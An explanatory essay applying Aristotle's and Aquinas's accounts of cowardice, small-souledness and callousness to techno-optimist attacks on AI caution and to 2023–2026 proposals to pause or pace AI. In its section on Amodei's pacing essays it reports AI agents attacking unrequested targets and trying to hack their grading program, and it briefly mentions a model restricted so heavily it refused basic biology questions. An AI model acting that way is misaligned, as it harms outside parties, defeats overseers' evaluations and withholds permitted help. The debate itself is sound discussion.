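# Is caution about AI timid, small-souled or callous? The techno-optimist charge and the replies to it

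## What do timidity, pusillanimity and callousness mean, and what does AI caution ask for?

AI caution is support for slowing, pausing, limiting or banning the development of the most capable artificial intelligence because of its dangers. Its supporters most often warn that people could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Techno-optimists, who hold that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that governments should rarely restrain it, think this caution is bad policy, and many also think it is a fault of character. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this complaint in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Accelerationists, the techno-optimists who want AI as fast as possible, make it most forcefully. They say that slowing AI is cowardly, shows a failure of ambition, and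 abandons the sick and the poor whom AI would help. Their opponents answer that the danger is real and that risking everyone's life for speed is also a vice, recklessness.

Timidity, pusillanimity and callousness are old vices, and a person can have one without the others. Whether people who urge caution about AI are guilty of any of them depends on what the vice is and on what those people want.

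### The vices

Most of the vocabulary goes back to Aristotle, who taught in Athens in the fourth century BC and placed each virtue of character at a mean between too much and too little. This mean is "relative to us", so the right amount depends on the person. It is not a recommendation of moderation, though readers often take it for one. In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts it with the numerical middle, which is the same for everybody, as six is the middle between two and ten. He explains the difference with an athlete's diet. If ten pounds of food a day is too much for someone and two pounds too little, the trainer does not therefore prescribe six, which might be too little for the famous athlete Milo and too much for a beginner.

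The same is true of feelings such as fear, confidence, anger and pity, which a person can feel too much or too little. A person hits the mean by having these feelings "at the right times", about the right things and the right people, for a good reason and in a fitting manner. Virtue is a settled disposition to choose that response, and the right response is the one a prudent person would choose by reasoning. Aristotle gives no formula for finding the mean, but he does offer practical advice, such as pulling away from the error one is prone to.

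So we have no reason to favor a policy just because it falls halfway between two others. If one camp wants to race and another wants to stop, the right course may be to go at half speed, but it may just as well be to race or to stop.

Aristotle also says that some actions and feelings, such as theft, murder and envy, have no mean because their names already imply that they are wrong. Adultery, for example, is wrong whoever it is with and whenever it happens. He puts cowardly actions in the same class, so although a person can feel the right amount of fear, cowardice is always a fault. Anyone who calls AI caution cowardly therefore needs to show that the fear exceeds the danger. Anyone who calls the other side reckless must likewise justify the charge.

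In the third book of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle describes courage as a mean with regard to two feelings, fear and confidence, which is less tidy than the usual picture of a single line from cowardice to rashness. Fear is the expectation of something bad, and there is nothing wrong with it in itself. It is right to fear disgrace, for instance, and a man who doesn't is shameless, even if some people call him brave. Courage proper concerns death, the worst of evils, and strictly speaking death in battle, because a soldier can show prowess and die nobly there, while a man who drowns or falls ill cannot. Modern readers will want to include dangers outside battle, and the basic account still applies when they do. The courageous person does fear what is fearful, but stands his ground as reason directs and for a noble end. Aristotle allows that some things are fearful beyond human strength,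 and that every sensible person fears those.

Courage involves both fear and confidence, so there are more than two ways to fail at it. The coward fears too much, and fears the wrong things in the wrong way. He also has too little confidence, and Aristotle calls him a despairing sort of person because confidence goes with hope. The rash man has too much confidence in the face of real danger. He is often a pretender who copies the brave man where he can. In the standard English translation, rash men "wish for dangers beforehand but draw back when they are in them", while the brave are quiet beforehand. Another kind of person, for whom Greek had no name, lacks fear altogether. Aristotle thinks he would have to be mad or insensible to fear "neither earthquakes nor the waves", as people said of the Celts.

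In the quarrel over AI, this splits the charge of cowardice in two. An accuser may mean that the cautious overrate the danger, or he may grant the danger and mean that they underrate people's ability to deal with it, and so despair too early. Evidence about how dangerous AI is bears on the first complaint, while the second depends on whether engineers and governments can make it safe. The charge of recklessness splits too. A developer who has never thought about the danger lacks fear, but one who writes at length about catastrophe and builds anyway has the fear and, if he errs, trusts too much in his own skill.

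Aristotle also holds that facing danger counts as courage only when the end is worth it. He calls it soft and cowardly to seek death as an escape from poverty, love or pain.

Timidity is a disposition to fear more than the danger warrants, whereas cowardice is failing to do what one ought because of such fear. Many timid people do their duty despite their fear.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, took over Aristotle's scheme and gave each failure a separate question in his *Summa Theologiae*. In *Of Fear*, he lists three vices opposed to fortitude, his word for courage: fear, fearlessness and daring. He calls the first "fear" or "timidity" interchangeably, and his translators remark that "cowardice" would otherwise be the better word. Aquinas argues that fear becomes a sin when it is disordered, that is, when it makes someone run from what, according to reason, he should endure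 for the sake of something he ought to value more. Running is not a sin when it is the reasonable thing to do. This is his answer to the objection that fear is a passion and nobody deserves blame for a passion.

Aquinas counts fearlessness as a vice, although in his question on the subject he cites, as an objection, a proverb that praises the just man as "bold as a lion". He reasons that people fear for what they love, so someone without fear may love life too little, unless the cause is pride or dullness. An accelerationist who says that cautious people don't love the sick enough might therefore face the reply that he isn't afraid for the living because he loves them too little.

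The third vice, daring, is usually called foolhardiness. Catholic Treasury Network, summarising Aquinas, defines it as a "foolish and unreasonable rushing into dangers" that nobody needs to meet. AI developers dispute that the danger is unnecessary when they argue that they must build because a rival or a hostile state will otherwise get there first. In his treatise *Fortitude*, Aquinas makes martyrdom, rather than bold action, the principal act of courage, and martyrdom consists in standing fast and attacking nobody.

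Pusillanimity, literally smallness of soul, is a less familiar fault today. Its opposite is magnanimity, greatness of soul. In the fourth book, Aristotle compares what people are worthy of with what they think they are worthy of. The magnanimous person is worthy of great things and knows it, while the vain person claims more than he merits. Someone who merits little and claims little is merely sensible. The pusillanimous person, whom some translators call "unduly humble", claims less than he merits. Aristotle thinks this fault looks worst in the most able people, since they would presumably have claimed even less if they had merited less.

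The great things in question are mainly honours, but Aristotle thinks that a low opinion of oneself also affects conduct, and that such people "stand back even from noble actions and undertakings". He considers this more common than vanity, and worse. The passage strongly supports the accusers of AI caution, but the rest of the chapter complicates their case. The magnanimous man walks slowly and speaks in a deep voice. He ignores trifling dangers and faces great ones, and he holds back from action except where a great work or a great honour is at stake. Aristotle thinks that people hurry because they take too many things seriously.

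Aquinas moves the emphasis from honour to power. He argues in *Of Pusillanimity* that everything in nature tends towards action that matches its power. Presumption makes a man strive for more than he can do, while pusillanimity makes him refuse what he can do. His example is the parable of the talents in the Gospel of Matthew. A master going abroad leaves money with three servants. Two trade with it and double it, but the third buries his share and returns it whole, and the master punishes him. For Aquinas, the servant's fault was the "fainthearted fear" that kept him from using what he had.

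Aquinas measures pusillanimity against a person's power, so calling AI caution pusillanimous assumes that humanity can build superintelligence and keep control of it. If it can't, those who hold back have judged humanity's power correctly, and going ahead is presumptuous.

None of these texts has a chapter on callousness, but Aristotle does remark that people can feel too little pity as well as too much, just as they can with fear. Callousness is feeling too little pity, which means not being moved, or not being moved enough, by the suffering of others. It is a failure of compassion, not of judgment. A drug regulator may grieve for the patients who are waiting and still withhold a medicine because she thinks it will harm more of them than it helps. Even if she is wrong and people die because of her mistake, she isn't callous. She would be callous if the patients had never occurred to her.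 Aristotle also says that pity should be felt toward "the right people", which is hard to apply to the AI dispute because both camps appeal to pity, one for people who are ill today and the other for people whom a disaster would kill.

Timidity, pusillanimity and callousness are faults in people. A policy can be mistaken even if none of its supporters has these faults, and a frightened person can support the correct policy. So the accusers have to show both that the cautious are wrong about what to do and that too much fear, too small a view of human powers or too little pity led them to be wrong.

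### The proposals

Arguments for caution about AI often rely on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved the harm. The principle doesn't specify what action to take, and since 2023 advocates of caution have asked for very different things.

The first demand to reach a wide public was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. They wanted the laboratories to spend the time on shared safety rules. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause, but the laboratories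 continued their work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. On that view, a few months' delay would help little. They call for a worldwide ban by treaty, with international supervision of advanced AI chips and governments ready to enforce the ban.

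In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the next large initiative, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "Frontier" AI means the most capable models at a given time, and pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of their abilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories worried that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

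That is a request for a means of slowing AI development, and it leaves open when anyone should use it. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Other coverage missed this distinction. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story carried by ABC13 Houston, said the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Some of the signatories do want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment calling on the world to coordinate "to slow down the race", while John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote only of a "possible need" for ways to coordinate. Still, a critic who relies on the headline will attack a demand that the joint statement does not contain.

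Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did call for slowing down two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. And in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with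 authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. Whether or not his timing is right, he reasons like Aristotle's trainer, changing the amount of caution as the circumstances change. Amodei also says that Anthropic has sought "a middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. That alone doesn't meet Aristotle's standard, because the midpoint between two extremes can still be the wrong amount, as six pounds of food can be for a particular athlete.

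*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into five proposals for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the most concrete. It would bar a company from using a significantly stronger new model to improve later models for a period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes developers can build it safely.

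In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model of AI progress to estimate how much delay this would cause. He assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he admits is generous. His median estimate is that full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's first experiment, a waiting period of 14 days, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout. These estimates have wide ranges and come from one group's model, but they put the delay from this kind of pacing at months at most.

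Lifland himself wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. He expects it to take many years to make the risk very small.

On November 30, 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published a proposal. They want AI companies to accept "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,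 points out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In a comment under the same title, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too quick, since a duty to prove safeguards would constrain companies if somebody enforced it, but he has a point until somebody does.

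A ban, a pause and pacing are different proposals, so a charge that fits one may not fit another. Aristotle's two feelings, fear and confidence, help to sort them. Yudkowsky and Soares have great fear and very little confidence that anyone can master the danger soon. Amodei shares much of the fear, but he is confident that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". A critic who thinks the danger is imaginary will object to all three proposals. One who thinks it is real but manageable will object to the ban but hardly to Amodei's position. Amodei looks rash to critics on the other side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence.

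The charge of callousness depends mostly on the length of the delay. If people die because of delay, a longer one means more deaths. The proposals range from the staff statement, which slows nobody by itself, to a waiting period, which Lifland puts at a few months, to a ban with no end date. It is also hard to accuse Amodei of forgetting the sick. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

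The charge of pusillanimity applies most clearly to a ban. Amodei, Altman and Brockman all mean to build very powerful AI, so nobody can accuse them of refusing to use their abilities. Even for a ban or a pause of many years, the charge depends largely on whether there are conditions for lifting it. Lifland wants to prevent dangerous systems only until developers know with high confidence how to make them safe, and someone who postpones a great work until he is able to do it has not yet refused it.

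## Who accuses AI caution of these vices, and in what words?

### The manifesto

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. On October 16, 2023, seven months after the open letter that asked for a pause, he posted the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's website. It has about 5,200 words in fifteen parts, and much of it is short declarations beginning "We believe".

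In a few lines on AI, Andreessen calls it a universal problem solver and says medicine is still in the Stone Age compared with what people and machines could do together. He expects AI to fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder". 404 Media took him to mean that impeding AI in any way is murder, which is a fair reading because he makes no exception for short or well-founded delays. Whether keeping a life-saving machine from existing can ever amount to killing is a question for moral philosophy. Even if it can, his claim about "any deceleration" depends on the balance of deaths, and he neither estimates how many people would die because of a year's delay nor subtracts the deaths AI itself might cause.

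Andreessen says techno-optimists believe in courage and ambition, along with aggression, persistence and strength. "We are not primitives, cowering in fear of the lightning bolt," he writes, in a line Jones (2023) quoted in Fortune. He calls people the apex predator and says "the lightning works for us". He thinks the world could easily hold 50 billion people, and that many more will live on other planets. The enemies he names include whatever is "anti-ambition" or "anti-greatness", and Nietzsche's Last Man, who wants only comfort. Lightning is an odd example, though. Benjamin Franklin rightly thought it dangerous, and the first useful product of research into it was his lightning rod, a safety device.

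Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, "not bad people". He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "existential risk" (a danger that could destroy humanity or its future). He portrays the people who hold these ideas as captives whose "fears are unwarranted" and whom techno-optimists should free. So he mostly accuses them of timidity, and of the despair that Aristotle saw in the coward. But he also accuses people themselves when he attributes to fashionable elites a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death, and when he makes his charge of murder.

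He is harshest about the precautionary principle. He says that it would have stopped nearly all progress since people first used fire, that its inventors wanted to block civilian nuclear power, and that it is "deeply immoral". His account of its origin is doubtful, since most accounts trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s, where clean air was a main concern. The objection about fire works against the strictest versions, which forbid a technology until somebody has proved it safe, because nobody could have proved fire safe. It is weak against versions that only allow a government to act before it has proof of harm, and most AI caution needs only those.

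The manifesto describes the poor as people whom technology will make rich. In a podcast episode about the manifesto, first aired the same month and reposted by the firm in January 2026, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed how technology could improve quality of life and support marginalized communities. Someone who holds this view could easily go on to accuse anyone who slows technology of abandoning those communities.

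### Verdon and Vance

Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints" whose work he recommends, including the Twitter account @BasedBeffJezos. It belongs to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and quantum computing researcher who founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can, many of whom worry about AI.

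Verdon argues from physics, regarding life and civilization as processes that capture energy and use it to grow. In e/acc's founding notes of 2022, he and his fellow founders urged people to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and more intelligent civilizations, and they professed no special allegiance to biological life. On this view, growth is nearly a duty, and people who slow AI are refusing to grow. Of the old vices, that is closest to pusillanimity. Callousness is barely part of the charge, because e/acc values the spread of intelligence in any form, whereas Andreessen's argument depends on the patients.

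Physics doesn't support Verdon's conclusion, because thermodynamics describes what tends to happen, which is no guide to what anyone ought to do. And if the universe does favor greater intelligence over billions of years, a five-year delay is too small to matter.

In 2026 Verdon gave a long interview for a documentary film called *Machine God*. The podcast version, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, has chapters titled "Accelerate or Die" and "Hyperstition vs AI Doom". Hyperstition is an accelerationist word for an idea that makes itself true because people act on it. Accelerationists apply it to pessimism about AI, arguing that if enough people expect a catastrophe, the most able will avoid the work, governments will clamp down, and the future will turn out badly as a result. This is a charge of too little confidence, and it has some truth, since expectations do affect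 what people attempt. But people also give warnings to prevent what they predict, so talk of doom can make doom more or less likely, depending on how listeners respond.

Another chapter concerns "doomers" and the centralization of power. Accelerationists have long argued that restrictions on AI would leave it in the hands of a few governments and large companies. This is a serious objection, but it has nothing to do with anyone's courage or kindness.

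Vice President JD Vance made the charge of timidity at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. The series had begun in England in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He said the AI future would be won by building, including power plants and chip factories, and not by "hand-wringing about safety". He thought people at such conferences were often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". He also described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and he warned against holding back from AI because it could seem dangerous too.

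"Hand-wringing" means worrying without acting, so Vance was accusing someone of a character flaw. His position on policy was milder. He said governments should concentrate on the opportunity, but not abandon all concerns about safety. He also suggested that when a very large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules serve the public or the company. That suspicion became the critics' main theme a year and a half later.

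### A patient who prefers delay

Emma Pierson's case is hard to reconcile with the charge that people who want slower AI have forgotten the sick. She is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. In June 2026 she was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. One in four women with her mutation develops breast cancer by 40, double the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother, who also has the mutation, developed it at 45. Dario Amodei became Pierson's mentor when she was a student and he was working on early cancer detection. He has since predicted that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and might cut cancer deaths by 95 percent.

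Yet in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, Pierson hopes for delay, and even hopes that OpenAI's next big model will disappoint. One reason is that she doubts faster AI would cure cancer soon. AI does best where it can generate endless data and try things freely, as in chess, mathematics and programming. Cancer research depends on experiments and clinical trials that take years, and researchers can't experiment freely on patients. Her other reason is that scientists have not yet made full use of the AI they have, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

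Pierson's other reason is that powerful AI will affect much more than medicine. If a cure for cancer were the only result, she writes, she would cheer. But she worries about jobs, inequality, surveillance and war, and she would rather wait longer for medical gains if society used the time to prepare. She points to the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so it restricted the model so heavily that it could not answer most basic questions in biology. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down altogether. She concludes that institutions are not ready.

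Very little of the accusers' vocabulary fits her. The danger nearest to her is cancer, so if she were timid, she would presumably want the cure as fast as possible. She has thought about the victims of delay because she is likely to be one. She is also ambitious for AI in medicine, her own field of research.

Still, Andreessen's manifesto suggests a reply to Pierson. She can accept a higher risk of cancer for herself, but a slower AI industry would impose the same wait on patients who never agreed to it. Some of them are dying now and have much less time than she has. Her doubts about a quick cure also make her sacrifice smaller, since she gives up little by waiting if faster AI would do little for cancer in the next decade. If it would do a great deal, other patients would lose a great deal by waiting. An accelerationist could even cite her best example against her. She says that precautions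 against biological weapons made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than the weaker models before it, so in that case caution hindered the work she cares about. A critic can make all these objections to her judgment about other people's interests without calling her callous.

### The objections to pacing in September 2026

By the autumn, heads of the companies racing to develop AI also wanted to slow down. In July, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, until then a leading proponent of acceleration, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its model training. He then said that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development". Amodei published his first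 essay on pacing on September 11. Altman endorsed it the same day, and Elon Musk also agreed.

At his golf resort in Ireland, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". The Next Web's *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (2026) records that he allowed for guardrails but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The following day he called the growing concern a "hoax". He denied the danger, hinted that the people raising it had bad intentions, and added that a slowdown would only help China. Critics in China complained that pacing was a "Cold War tactic", a phrase that TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* put to a group of experts.

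David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar until March, gave the most pointed answer. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Since they are the frontier, he wrote, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". But he said they should stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that makes companies pay for the harm their products do. He also doubted the independence of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which Amodei had named as a suitable inspector. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) quotes him as writing that if the companies insisted on their own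 system of rules, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to make its regulators serve its interests.

Sacks is right that nothing stops a company from slowing down by itself, and Anthropic later did so to a small extent. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that, along with its 14-day waiting period, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Sacks is less convincing on agreements between companies. He tells competitors to agree to hold back but refuses them legal protection for doing so, although American antitrust law restricts such agreements. Liability also falls short, because it deters only harms that a company can afford to pay for, and a disaster on the scale Amodei fears would cost more than any company is worth.

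The Slashdot editor EditorDavid (2026) collected several other objections from the same week in *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training AI, advised developers to "run as fast as you can". He saw no need for new regulation, because companies could hold back products until they knew them to be safe. A rule about release is reasonable for most goods, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke into other companies during a test.

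Michael Burry, the investor of *The Big Short*, called the executives' united front "self-serving". He argued that language models are not general intelligence, so there is nothing meaningful to slow down, and that warnings of danger work as advertising before a company goes public. Anthropic was already listed when it announced its waiting period at the end of November, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, said that AI companies stir up fear of extinction to avoid discussing present harms such as autonomous weapons. Unlike the techno-optimists, she objects that the companies are cautious about the wrong thing.

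Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that everyone should make fun of Anthropic now, recalling that Amodei had considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly in 2019. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full version of this early language model for fear it would be misused, and released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Of the September objections, this comes closest to a charge of timidity, and it at least rests on a case where the alarm proved too great.

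In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the technology writer Andrew Sharp accepted that anxiety about AI is rational but called the previous ten days of public discussion "absurd and irresponsible". Those ten days had begun with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

At the end of September, Ravi Kumar S, head of the IT services company Cognizant, opposed the policy in a TIME article, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*. He is hardly an accelerationist of Verdon's kind. Earlier that month, TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026) had described him as a businessman who thinks AI should amplify human labor, not eliminate it.

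Some people who want fast progress defended pacing. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, signed the July letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as explaining that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts the soldiers' saying that slow is smooth and smooth is fast. If Ball and Rao are right, someone can support pacing because they want fast progress, which is also why Andreessen opposes it.

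Huang disputes the policy but does not attack his opponents' characters. Sacks and Burry allege greed or bad faith. This conflicts with the charge of cowardice, because an executive who exaggerates a danger to secure a cartel or sell shares is not afraid of it. A critic who wants to make both accusations must make them against different people.

### Four separate claims

The accusers conflate four claims: that cautious people act out of fear, that they lack ambition, that they don't care about the victims of delay, and that delay does more harm than good. Andreessen makes all four in a single manifesto. Each claim depends on different facts, so an accuser may be right about any one and wrong about the others.

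Many of the cautious would admit to fear. Altman said in September that the public was "right to be afraid". To charge them with timidity, an accuser must show that the fear is excessive and that it, rather than the evidence, settled their view. A record of false alarms would support the charge, so LeCun's reminder about GPT-2 is relevant, although OpenAI was then worried about misuse, not loss of control. Stronger support would come from people whose alarm never changes, whatever new models do. Amodei, who rejected the 2023 pause, does not fit that description well. Altman's change of mind also followed an actual break-in.

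To support the charge of low ambition, the accuser must show both that people could control superintelligence and that the cautious hold back because they underrate human abilities. Someone who would still hold back after engineers had solved the safety problem would fit the description well. The person's other projects matter too, because trying to cure diseases with existing AI is also ambitious.

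Estimates of how many people would die because of delay cannot prove that advocates of caution are indifferent to those deaths. An accuser would have to check whether they mention patients at all, whether they try to reduce the harm from delay, for instance by exempting medical AI from the restrictions, and whether a higher death toll would change their minds. Pierson has clearly considered the patients, but that doesn't show that everyone who agrees with her has.

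Whether delay does more harm than good doesn't depend on anyone's character. To show that it does, the accuser needs to know how much sooner faster AI would bring cures and wealth, how many people that would save, and how far a delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. He also has to weigh people alive now against people who may live later. The answer will vary with the length of the delay. Andreessen has the most to prove because he wrote "any deceleration", so a single short delay that prevented more deaths than it caused would refute him. A critic who objects only to a long ban has far less to prove.

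## Is it cowardly to want AI slowed down?

A fear can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. A hiker who backs away from a harmless snake isn't timid if the snake looked like a viper. Likewise, whether it is timid to want AI slowed down depends on the evidence available now. If the catastrophe never comes, that alone won't prove the charge of timidity was right.

### How dangerous researchers think AI is

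Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no such record for the destruction of humanity by AI, so the usual substitute is to ask people who know the technology. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reports that over half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and that 72 percent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

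The question combines extinction with a permanent loss of power, so a respondent who answered 10 percent did not necessarily mean a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that between 38 and 51 percent answered 10 percent or more, depending on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the 2023 results for the wording that Alexander quotes, a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean.

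Critics think that such questions produce the alarm they seem to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 survey's framing and complained that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination and lost privacy. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, instead offered no scenario and asked what one thing about AI worried people most. In the summer of 2024 they wrote to almost 100,000 published AI researchers and analysed 4,260 replies. Only 3 percent named a risk to humanity's existence, and another 4 percent named alignment or control. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs were all named more often.

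These results don't contradict Grace's. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. But O'Donovan also found that 87 percent of researchers thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater, which is harder to reconcile with Grace's results. Someone who expects enormous benefits could consistently say this while seeing a 10 percent chance of extinction. However, many researchers who write "10 percent" on a form may not hold the belief firmly enough for it to affect their other opinions.

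Both surveys date from 2024, and opinion may have changed since. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Safety specialists tend to give higher figures. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high". These specialists know the arguments best, but many chose the work because they were already worried. Such selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on the subject at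 Harvard, the audience's median guess was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. Researchers in other parts of AI have less of this bias but are also less informed about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

The surveys can't establish how large the danger is, but they make it hard to dismiss the fear as a quirk of a few nervous people. Fear can also be fitting when the probability is low. If a surgeon told a healthy woman that an optional operation had a 5 percent chance of killing her, nobody would call her timid for refusing it. Because the loss from AI would be so great, anyone making the charge of timidity would have to show that the risk is far below what the median researcher thinks, perhaps hundreds of times lower.

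### Pinker's case against the danger

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that the danger from AI is overrated. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined but published an open letter with four arguments, which *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes and answers. Pinker first argues that people who predict doom misunderstand intelligence by treating it as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and finally to omniscience. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

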